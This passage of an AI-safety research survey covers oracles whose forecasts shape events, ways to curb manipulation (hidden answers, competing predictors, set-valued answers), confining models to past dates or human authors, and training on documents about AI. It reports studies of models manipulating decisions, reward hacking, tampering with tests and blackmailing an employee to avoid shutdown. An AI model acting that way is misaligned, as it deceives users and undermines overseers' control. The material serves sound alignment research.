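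A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to distort its answer, but it predicts what would happen if no one saw that answer, so its forecast can be wrong once announced. For that company, the only forecast that would have come true after being announced is 10.5. In the earlier example of a shortage that forecasts make more likely, the oracle would answer 0.2, and announcing that answer would raise the true chance to 0.3.

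Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, regards this as a basic flaw. People consult an oracle because they intend to act on its answer, so the assumption that they never read the answer is false as soon as they read it. The objection is strong when people need to know what will really happen, but weaker when they want a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks about future risks wants a prediction that will prove false because people act on it. That person needs to know what would happen if nobody acted.

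Training with this method is also slow. If the system erases one answer in 100, a developer needs a million questions to get 10,000 training examples. *Counterfactual Planning* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle plans with, but the oracle's answer then depends on how that model represents erasures.

Questions whose answers are hidden from the operators must also be properly resolved. For example, an oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment without having seen the oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes expect that operators who badly want an answer will ask again in different words. If they read the second answer, the oracle can influence the event that determines its reward.

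A developer could try to get the same effect from a language model with a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues say it is risky to describe a world where people ignore a powerful predictor, because this would be so strange that the model might infer that a hidden AI had taken over. They prefer a prompt in which people have promised to ignore the output if a random number generator gives a certain result, and it does. But this also raises the probability the model assigns to a hidden AI, because it may not treat the number as truly random.

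Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose limiting the oracle's influence by restricting it to a short list of answers that people consider safe. This makes it much harder for the oracle to manipulate someone with a long, persuasive text. It doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers that are on the list, such as the name of a share that will rise because the oracle named it.

### Predictors that disregard their consequences

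Hiding answers is one way to achieve a more general property that Rubi and Johannes call consequence-blindness. A consequence-blind predictor chooses its forecast without considering any connection between that forecast and the world. It therefore treats everything else as fixed and has no reason to prefer one future to another.

Asking an oracle about an imaginary world does not guarantee that it will answer without trying to influence the real one. Rubi and Johannes compare this to asking someone whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about fiction, but the person may still choose an answer that will impress their friends. Similarly, an oracle asked about a world without oracles could choose its answer for its effect on the real world.

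The safest predictor would have no information indicating that anyone reads its answers. This is hard to achieve because removing a fact from a network requires finding every trace of it, and the model might infer it again from something as simple as the fact that machines can make predictions. It is easier to train a model to describe only a world in which nobody reads its answers, while leaving it information about its real situation. That model would still have the information it needs to influence people.

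A model could also know that a certain machine makes forecasts without realising that it is that machine. It would then face the same regress as predictors that predict one another. Rubi and Johannes worry that this could end at an arbitrary fixed point, though they think that would be safer than the model deliberately choosing one. They suggest having the model assume that a much simpler forecaster takes its place. The model then has nothing to choose, but someone has to pick the simpler forecaster.

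Hubinger and colleagues are not confident that developers can define consequence-blindness completely, let alone train for it. A forecast can affect its subject through the people who read it, other AI systems that anticipate it, and the questions people ask next. A model might also choose its answer as if it were choosing for all its copies. A model that considered only what its own output physically caused would avoid this problem, but nobody knows how to control which kind of reasoning a network learns.

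*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) requires a predictor to treat its own published forecasts as interventions instead of evidence. Suppose a model normally forecasts rain when there are dark clouds. Someone who reads the forecast can infer that there are clouds. If an engineer sets the forecast to 90% by hand, it is no longer evidence about the sky, but it can still affect what happens afterwards, for example by making people carry umbrellas.

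A model that answers questions of the second kind can estimate what each possible forecast would cause. The design also keeps those consequences from affecting training, so the predictor learns nothing about which forecasts would make its work easier. But a separate component, which the paper calls the Scaffold, must decide what to publish, so it still has to choose between several self-fulfilling forecasts.

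### Making predictors compete

Hudson's proposal starts from the observation that most forecasts influence events by influencing a decision. In its example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One kind of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast for this patient can be accurate, because a forecast above 70% leads to extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 70% or less leaves the risk at 90%. The forecast with the lowest loss is exactly 70%, at which the patient gets no extra care.

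The hospital could instead ask for two conditional forecasts, one with extra care and one without. An honest answer is then possible even though the forecast affects the decision, but the predictor can still lower its expected loss by lying about one of the options. The risk of death is 20% with extra care and 90% without, so an honest forecaster's expected squared error is 0.16 if the patient gets the care and 0.09 if not. The forecaster therefore does best by saying that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. The hospital then withholds the care, so nobody can check the false forecast against an outcome.

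Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general for a single forecaster. If the scoring rule does not favour particular outcomes or actions, it cannot ensure that the decision-maker always takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. Hudson gets around this by using at least two predictors and scoring each one against the others:

$$S_i = s(p_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(p_j)$$

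Here *s*(*p<sub>i</sub>*) is the ordinary score of predictor *i*'s forecast for the action that was taken, and *n* is the number of predictors. The resulting scores always add up to zero. An outcome that is easy to predict raises every predictor's ordinary score, so no predictor gains an advantage by causing one.

The proof shows that no lie that changes the decision can last. It assumes that the decision-maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast. Suppose both predictors say that extra care would raise the risk to 95%. Their scores are equal, so each gets zero. If one switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital gives the care. The honest predictor then has a loss of 0.16 against its rival's 0.72, so it gains 0.56.

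The opposite lie, making a bad option look so good that the hospital chooses it, also fails, because the other predictor can be honest about that option without changing the choice, and will score better. So in equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own answer, the hospital picks the best option. Hudson also proves that no other type of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this, so this incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

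The guarantee covers only forecasts for the action taken. Forecasts for other actions can remain somewhat wrong unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random among acceptable options. The guarantee also assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. The actions have to be specific too, because a forecast of which restaurant someone would enjoy can still influence what they order there. Describing actions in detail multiplies the number of options, but Hudson shows that a search that repeatedly halves the list needs only about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions.

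The rule can fail when both predictors are copies of one model. If each copy treats the other's answer as fixed, honesty improves its score. But if each treats the other's answer as always matching its own, its score is zero whatever it answers, so the rule gives it no incentive to be honest.

Hudson tested the method in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favoured actions with better predicted results. Hudson deliberately rewarded the models during training for influencing the decision. Without competition, they became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time.

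Models that competed against a copy of themselves kept improving on both measures, and so did the decision-maker's results. In one version, the copy gave identical answers and the training treated those answers as fixed, which avoids the problem of copies reasoning as if they were a single model. In another, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two slightly different answers.

A second experiment began with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Competition between slightly different answers removed this behaviour faster and more completely than training that ignored the forecast's influence. Competition between identical answers worked about as well as training that ignored this influence. The results are encouraging for repairing a model that has learned to steer, but they cannot show whether large language models would learn to steer in the first place,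 because Hudson built the steering into the training.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people and tries to remove only the predictor's freedom to choose among self-fulfilling answers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if given. Any rule for picking one of them affects what happens to the company, and a capable system might learn to exploit that rule.

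The proposed oracle reports a set of probabilities instead. Let *f*(*C*) be the chance of success if the oracle announces the set *C*. Heitzig requires that

$$C = \{f(C') : C' \subseteq C\}$$

The oracle answers with a set of probabilities, and readers may act on any part of it. Whichever part they choose, the resulting probability must be in the set, and every probability in the set must result from some such choice. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that at least one set meets this condition and that one of these sets is contained in all the others. The oracle reports that smallest set, so it can't choose between answers.

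A program can build the set by starting with one number and adding others. In the example, it starts with 0.4, the chance of success if the oracle announces nothing. Announcing 0.4 would lead to a chance of about 0.31, so the program adds that number, then does the same for every combination of the numbers so far. The final set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with a few isolated values up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the process never reaches them from 0.4.

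The answer is simpler if the oracle may report only intervals. If a higher forecast never lowers the true chance, and the reaction to an interval always falls within the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it, the oracle's interval runs from the chance with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. For the shortage, it would report 0.2 to 0.4, where 0.2 is the chance without a forecast and 0.4 is the forecast that would be accurate once announced.

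A predictor can still answer with an interval when no single probability would be correct once announced. For a traffic jam that happens only if nobody expects it, an honest predictor would give an interval from 0 to 1, which does not help anyone decide whether to drive.

The rule also shifts some choices to the designer. In the startup example, the starting point of 0.4 determines which futures the answer includes. Heitzig's broader alternative contains every self-fulfilling forecast and runs from 0.10 to 0.90. There is no agreed reason to prefer either answer, and the founder might make very different plans depending on which one they read.

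To build either set, the oracle has to estimate how people would react to many announcements that nobody will make. Only the real announcement produces an outcome to learn from, so errors about the others could go unnoticed. Heitzig suggests training a network to make these estimates and using a separate program to search for the set. The network then has no incentive to influence the result, as long as no training signal passes back through the search.

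### When other predictors anticipate the answer

A counterfactual oracle stops working as intended if other predictors are answering the same question. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each use one to forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices on the assumption that nobody will read its own forecast but people will read the other's.

If each forecast is hidden separately, the two forecasts depend on each other, as they do for a model and its copy. For the shortage, both oracles would forecast 0.4 instead of 0.2, the value for a world without forecasts. For events with several fixed points, such as a bank run, the two oracles could agree on any of them, which brings back the choice that the method was supposed to remove.

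Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question for this reason. They want a forecast of what would happen if both answers stayed hidden, not just one. An operator who controls both oracles could use a single random draw to hide both answers. Competing companies would have to coordinate their draws and give up their forecasts whenever the draw required it.

Having each oracle predict what would happen if it did not exist fails in a similar way. With one oracle, the answer in the shortage example is 0.2. With two, each makes its prediction for a world where only the other exists, and the answer is 0.3. With ten, the answer is almost exactly 0.4. Even a single oracle may predict that people who wanted its answer badly enough would build a replacement, and it would then have to predict the replacement's answer.

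Hubinger and colleagues conclude that it is probably necessary to ask only about worlds with no powerful AI. This is stricter than the condition for avoiding misaligned authors, which allows powerful AI systems if they have the intended aims. Even a perfectly honest predictor in the imagined world could recreate the problem if people there acted on its forecasts.

The stricter condition rules out many useful questions. Rubi and Johannes think that people in a world without AI could still produce good alignment research, but not good policies for delaying dangerous AI, because they would have no such AI to delay. It is also unclear what counts as a predictor. Human forecasters can set off a stock market bubble without any technical help, so no realistic world is free of self-fulfilling forecasts. Developers also have no direct way to train a model to answer questions about a world where AI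 is impossible, because a random draw can hide an answer but can't place a training question in such a world.

Methods that accept the forecast's influence do not need such a world. Heitzig's oracle can include other predictors' reactions in its estimate of what an announcement would cause, if it can estimate those reactions well enough. Hudson's method protects against influence on the decision that the forecasts inform. If competitors' models anticipate those forecasts and act on them separately, the decision-maker has to include those actions among the conditions. Otherwise, the predictors can again gain or lose by what they cause.

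## Whether a model can be confined to a chosen time, source or kind of author

To avoid misaligned authors and rival forecasts, developers need to control which world a model predicts. They can put a date or a source in the prompt, label the training documents, or leave some documents out. Researchers have tried all of these methods, mostly for other purposes, such as imitating historical writers or keeping later news out of financial forecasts.

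### Dates in the future

A model given a heading dated 2050 could predict what people will write in 2050, or it could predict a present-day page that pretends to come from 2050. The only future-dated pages in its training data are of the second kind. Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2023 that models mostly predicted such pages. When they told GPT-3.5 to write from a later date, it still tended to use "today" to mean the real present. They also asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, and it often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 even if it had accepted the same excerpt with an earlier date.

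These tests were informal and the model's answers were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of Democratic success in the midterms in years without midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July, so its answers did not depend on whether the date suited the article.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured models' sense of the present more carefully, in two ways. The researchers asked models directly for the current year. They also gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2030 there", and found the first year for which a present or future verb was more likely than a past one. In 13 base models, this switch came within an average of 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

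The researchers then told a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant that the current year was some year between 1900 and 2250. When asked for the year, it gave the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its verbs switched tense at that year only 1.7% of the time. The switch always fell between 2019 and 2030, so the assistant could say that it was 1950 and still write about 2010 in the past tense. Some larger models switched tense at the stated year more often, up to 53.3% of the time in one with 27 billion parameters, so leading models may do better.

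Fine-tuning the small model on examples with every year shifted by a fixed amount changed the year it stated as the current one, but the year at which its verbs switched tense matched the target only when the target was fairly close to the present. With a target of 2223, the verbs still switched tense at 2022. Editing the network's weights moved the switch to within six years of all eight targets, but the model still gave the current year as 2022 or 2023. The switch also moved forward by two years in the second stage of OLMo 2's pretraining, which used a different mix of documents.

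That result gives some support to a proposal from Hubinger and colleagues to train models on documents in chronological order, so that a model always predicts text written after what it has already seen. They note that a model trained this way might learn to predict only a short time ahead. Verb tenses are also weak evidence of whether a model can predict the content of future writing. A more direct test would be to give an older model the headings and dates of articles published after its training data ended, and compare its continuations with the real articles.

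### Dates in the past

Past dates are easier to test because the real text exists. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three assistants that were told to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. They switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time when asked directly about later facts, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ended in 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them had not yet happened.

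Models that reason before answering did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70–72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48–53%. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports further gains from prompts that ask for recall, again mostly on indirect questions. Indirect effects remain a serious problem for predicting a world without AI, because a model may easily avoid mentioning chatbots while its predictions about jobs, schools and research still reflect them.

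Models also used to have difficulty imitating the style of a period. For *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A separate network that estimated dates from style placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century, and giving GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one did not help. When they asked models questions as if it were 1914, up to 20% of the answers included remarks such as a comment that something was not yet known in 1914.

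A smaller version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on period text fooled the dating network but not human experts. The experts had to pick the real passage from a set of four, and they chose it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time.

Recent models are much better at matching the style of a chosen date. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer as particular kinds of writer between 1831 and 1930, such as an American fashion writer of the 1870s. The style of GPT-6 Astra's answers was typically within about four years of the requested date. But its answers to the writing tasks scored 71 for content, on a scale where real period answers average 90. It tended to exaggerate whatever now seems old-fashioned, for example by making female characters too pious.

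The description of the writer affected the content of the model's predictions as well as their style. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong descriptions, its content scores fell by 6 to 14 points, with the largest drop on the writing tasks.

The same study found that reasoning models could usually recognise their own poor imitations. When shown one of their failed answers beside a real one, they picked the real one 71–84% of the time. This is a problem for conditioning, because a model that continues its own imitation of an 1884 writer has evidence that the text is a modern imitation, and may have more the longer it writes.

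### Labels on training documents

During training, developers can also tell a model where each document came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the source website before each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way performed as well on standard tests as one trained without website names on 50% more text.

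The labels also gave some control over the finished model. It produced less toxic text after a Wikipedia address. It answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly after the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also worked, although they appeared on no training document. The model had apparently learned to treat an address as a description of the kind of page that follows.

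Labelling training documents by web address is weaker than controlling the author. Gao and colleagues found that the training benefit remained when they replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, which suggests that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. They found that topic labels could also help, but *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports faster training from web addresses and no noticeable change from topic or quality labels. Neither study labelled documents as human or AI writing.

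Even if developers added such labels, a model would have to weigh them against the text. Suppose that human and AI authors are equally likely at first, and that one AI-written document in 1,000 wrongly carries a "human" label. The label then favours a human author by about 1,000 to 1. If small signs of machine writing in a long passage together favour an AI by 22,000 to 1, an AI is still the more likely author by about 22 to 1. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep training labels as accurate as possible and never deliberately train on false ones.

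Labels may also change how much a model infers from the text itself. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at working out hidden properties from short prompts. With longer prompts, the two did about equally well. If natural language works the same way, labels would not stop a model from identifying an AI author in a long document.

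Labels could also let developers check which author a model is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues suggest inserting the date and web address at random points in training documents. Developers could then interrupt any text with the start of such a label and see how the model completes it. The website experiment did not test this idea, because its model was not trained to predict the labels. Early tests had suggested that such training slightly reduced performance.

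### Models that have read only old text

The most reliable way to keep later knowledge out of a model is never to train on it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest model they know of that was trained only on historical text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a smaller model with an earlier cut-off, and *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes one trained on classical Chinese.

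| Model | Parameters | Training text | Later material found |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, up to 1930 | Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War, the United Nations |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, 1700–1913 | The founding of Czechoslovakia, the 1964 Civil Rights Act |
| Lüshi-1840 | 0.98 billion | 1.28 billion characters, before 1840 | Some later text among the books |

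These models are weak by current standards. On a set of grade-school science questions, talkie scored 55.8% and TypewriterLM 43.3%, while a modern model with only four billion parameters scored 77.4%. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web text, with the same design and amount of computing. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Scanning errors probably cause part of the remaining gap. In a separate test, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions.

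A model trained only on old text can still learn some newer skills. After seeing a few examples of Python code, talkie wrote correct one-line programs, although its training text ends in 1930, before digital computers. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far from able to automate alignment research.

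Wrong dates can let later text into the training data. Luo and colleagues traced both of TypewriterLM's leaks in the table to a library catalogue that dated some journals by their first issue, so a volume from the 1960s could be dated before 1913. Modern introductions and footnotes in old books also add later text.

Tests of the finished model may not reveal such leaks. Under the more lenient of two standards, the conversational version of talkie gave correct information about 53.3% of the test events from before its cut-off and 0.9% of later ones. TypewriterLM's versions leaked less, but they were also correct about far fewer of the earlier events, so a low leakage rate can reflect a weak model. Liu found that Lüshi-1840, relative to a modern model, predicted descriptions of events after 1840 less well than those of earlier events, as hoped. But none of the tests detected the later text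 that an audit had found in the training books.

Post-training can reintroduce modern influences into a model trained on historical text. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's replies and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to the period, and an earlier version replied in listicles after this process. Luo and colleagues restricted TypewriterLM's training answers to words from the historical source and a short list of function words, but AI systems still helped to write the questions and select the examples. In both cases, only the base model comes close to predicting text as if AI did not exist.

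Despite its poor test scores, talkie's base version was better than any other model tested in *Chronologic* at giving real period answers a higher probability than false or anachronistic ones. Leading commercial models wrote much better answers, but the researchers could not measure the probabilities those models gave to real period answers. A model trained on old text seems to reflect more accurately what people of the time would write, though a strong modern model is better at producing a single convincing example.

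A cut-off can also be recent. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918, also describes ChronoGPT, a family of models with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained separate networks on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024 and combined them, switching off any network whose slice ended after the date of the question. This reduced errors caused by later knowledge by up to 15%. For safety, the most useful cut-off is probably around 2021, because hardly anyone published AI-written text before 2022 and far more text is available than with a 1930 cut-off.

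### Text about AI and text by AI

Filters for text *by* AI systems have to look for different things than filters for text *about* them. A cut-off in 2021 would remove almost all of the first kind but leave decades of the second. Even a collection that ends in 1930 can include Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers wipe out humanity.

| | Written by a person | Written by an AI |
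|---|---|---|
| About AI | A novel about a rogue computer | A chatbot's essay on the future of work |
| About something else | A family recipe | A chatbot's product description |

Filtering by topic would remove both texts in the top row and leave the product description, while filtering by authorship would remove both texts in the right-hand column and leave the novel. Removing the novel might affect how a model expects AI characters to behave, but it would not stop the model from inferring that an AI wrote a document. Removing AI-written text makes AI authors less common in the data, but the model can still learn from people's writing that they exist.

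An authorship filter needs a reliable detector, and current detectors are not good enough. Suppose AI systems wrote a third of an English text collection. Deleting everything that Open Pangram flagged would leave a collection that was still about 13% AI-written, at the error rates Visokay and colleagues measured. A detector that caught 99% of AI text, with the same rate of false alarms, would leave about 0.5%. In a collection of ten trillion tokens, that is about 50 billion tokens, nearly as much as TypewriterLM's entire training collection.

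AI-written text is much harder to detect when it has been deliberately disguised. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that two leading commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, missed more than 96% of AI-written text after a program had rewritten it to seem human. They also flagged 14.9% and 8.9% of original research abstracts from 2023 to 2025, though AI may have written some of those. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) reports a test of five other detectors, mostly older methods, on human text and AI rewrites. Given a random text of each kind, only one detector would rank the AI text as more machine-like over 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

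The AI text that gets past a filter is also likely to be the most human-looking. A model trained on it could learn that AI authors sometimes write exactly like people, so a human style would be weaker evidence of a human author. Records of where text came from avoid this problem if developers can trust them. For example, developers could accept a page archived in 2015 without running a detector on it.

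### When an AI acts through human writers

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that perhaps the most damaging objection to filtering is that it would miss text a misaligned superintelligence had persuaded people to write. This objection matters more when developers ask for work that people rarely produce. In the earlier example, the chance of a misaligned author was about 8%. Suppose a perfect filter removes everything AI systems write themselves, but they can still get equally good text published through people, one hundredth as often. The chance that a misaligned AI is behind the text then falls to about 0.5%. If the developers instead ask for work that people produce 100 times less often, the chance rises back to about 8%.

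With these invented numbers, the filter is still worth having, because developers can safely ask for better work than they could without it. The filter fails when a request is so demanding that an AI working through people becomes a likely explanation for the result. Training on text from before capable AI existed answers the objection better, because no AI could have influenced the people who wrote it.

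### The conditions that developers can impose now

A prompt can get a strong model to adopt a date, a style and much of a writer's outlook, and labels can steer a model towards the answers found on a certain kind of website. Neither reliably makes a model predict as if it lacked knowledge it has. No experiment described here shows that a prompt or label can keep a model predicting a human author when the text itself suggests an AI wrote it. Future dates are the least certain case, because there is still no good evidence that a model given one predicts text from the future rather than a present-day imitation of it.

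Developers can keep most later information out of a model only by choosing its training text, and this method is only as reliable as the dates on the documents. The closest they could come today to a predictor of human authors is therefore a base model trained on carefully dated text from before about 2022, without post-training that relies on newer AI systems. It would have much less information about recent research than current models do. Its training text would still include a great deal about AI, and it could still write as an AI character if prompted to.

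## Whether expectations about AI survive later training

To test whether text about AI affects how assistants behave, researchers have trained models on machine-written articles, stories and reports about AI, a method called synthetic document training. They measured the models' behaviour before and after post-training. The documents strongly affect base models, but the results for finished assistants and agents conflict.

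### Effects on base models

For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of documents. One set (149.9 million tokens) describes Claude as cheating to get reward whenever it can, and the other (92.3 million tokens) describes it as never doing so. The documents discuss cheating but contain no examples of it.

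The researchers trained several base models on each set of documents and then gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as writing a persuasive phone review, where exaggeration counted as cheating. A Haiku base model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, originally cheated on 4.1% of the tasks. The rate rose to 7.2% after training on the documents about a cheating Claude and fell to 2.9% after training on those about an honest one. For the largest model in the study, the rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set and fell to 3.5% with the second. Two of the smaller models only partly followed this pattern, as one did not cheat more after the first set and another did not cheat less after the second.

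*Alignment Pretraining* describes a larger experiment, in which Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses selected documents. For some models, they added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the training data.

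The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the AI's own. Most of the questions (2,671) came from articles about AI safety. For each of these, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the aligned choice in a similar situation, and about as many in which it makes the misaligned one. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks. The researchers generated no documents for them, so the models' answers to these questions show whether the effect carries over to new situations.

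The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. For the post-trained models, the prompt told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Change to the training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
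| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Misaligned AIs added in midtraining | 67 | 60 | 42 | 38 |
| Misaligned AIs added after midtraining | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Aligned AIs added in midtraining | 6 | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Aligned AIs added after midtraining | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

When the researchers spread documents about misaligned AIs through the whole of training, the rate at which the model chose the misaligned answer rose from 45% to 51%, but the rate on held-out questions did not change. Guessing would give 50%, so both figures are close to chance and are weak evidence that base models expect AI systems to misbehave.

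The other base-model results are clearer. Adding only a tenth as many documents near the end of training raised the rate to 67% or 74%, and most of the increase carried over to the held-out questions. Documents about aligned AIs reduced the rate to 9% or less at every stage. Base models can therefore learn either expectation, and the documents they are trained on last have the most influence.

Filtering text about AI out of the pretraining data reduced the rate at which the base model chose the misaligned answer from 45% to 31%, which suggests that ordinary text about AI makes this choice somewhat more likely. But the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, including general discussion of AI as well as stories about hostile machines, so the result does not show which kind of text mattered.

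### What post-training removed

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Some of these taught the models to refuse harmful requests, but few dealt with AI systems that deceive people or seek power.

The model trained throughout on documents about misaligned AIs ended up making misaligned choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with no added documents. Turner had asked for an experiment close to this one, and had feared the opposite result. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned a lot about it. They have little evidence for this, and they could not explain why the same model's rate of misaligned choices had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, when the proportion of documents about misaligned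 AIs had not changed. Each version of the model also comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Documents about misaligned AIs had a lasting harmful effect when added late. After post-training, the models trained on them chose the misaligned answer 42–43% of the time, about nine points more than the model with no added documents. The benefit of documents about aligned AIs also lasted, though post-training reduced it in the models trained on them late. In the model trained on them after midtraining, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 1% to 9%.

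Hu and colleagues found that realistic post-training removed most of the harm. They tried supervised training on example conversations, and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Both eliminated nearly all the extra deception, and attempts to tamper with the tests that graded the model's code fell to around zero. In one version of the reinforcement learning, deceptive reasoning remained at 1.5%, compared with 0.1% for a model that had not read the documents.

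Milder effects lasted longer. Models that had read about a cheating Claude still cheated slightly more after every kind of post-training, although Hu and colleagues caution that some of these differences may not be significant. Models that had read about an honest Claude still cheated less after reinforcement learning, but not after supervised training. Hu and colleagues suggest that supervised training removes more of the effect because its examples come from outside the model, while in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers.

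For the most harmful behaviour, these results support the AI Futures Project's view that post-training matters more than pretraining, but another experiment in the study complicates that view. Hu and colleagues trained models on helpful conversations until they almost never reasoned about maximising reward, then trained them in a simple environment that rewarded cheating. All the models learned to cheat more, but those previously trained on text about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward far more often than the others. So a tendency that doesn't show in a model's behaviour can apparently still affect what the model learns next.

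### Conversations and tasks with tools

Two-option questions are very different from the work that assistants and agents do. OpenAI tested more realistic behaviour in March 2026, using the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* and a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three then had supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect.

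On the two-option questions, the model trained on text about aligned AIs did best and the one trained on text about misaligned AIs did worst, as expected. But all three models usually chose the aligned answer, and the gaps between them were smaller than among the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions.

The ranking disappeared in seven tests of conversation, which included tests of deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations and of willingness to remove safety checks. The model that had read about aligned AIs and the one that had read about misaligned AIs scored about the same on five of the tests. The first did better on a blackmail test, and the second on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well on every test as the model that had read neither set. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment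 failures of any kind may make it easier for reinforcement learning to teach a model good behaviour.

OpenAI also tested the models as agents, for example by giving them coding problems that they could solve only by cheating. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

The models in these tests had no safety training, so safety training cannot have hidden an effect. Either the documents taught the models something too narrow to affect realistic behaviour, or the reasoning training removed the effect. In the conversation and agent tests, additional reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents did.

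Anthropic got a very different result. It had found in 2025 that several companies' models would blackmail people in a fictional test, where an AI with access to a company's email learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee up to 96% of the time.

Anthropic trained base models on documents discussing Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters who behave as it describes. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Even 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misconduct in tests of this kind. A larger collection of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Another collection, of more than 300 million tokens, reduced it from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the company added documents. These models were then trained only on a general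 set of example conversations that included little or no safety training.

To test whether the benefit would last, Anthropic trained four versions of a Haiku-sized model with reinforcement learning. Three of them had already been trained on documents about the constitution. The versions that were better aligned at the start stayed better aligned throughout. But the reinforcement learning used only tasks that reward harmless behaviour, so it reinforced what the documents had taught. Anthropic does not claim that the documents would keep a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

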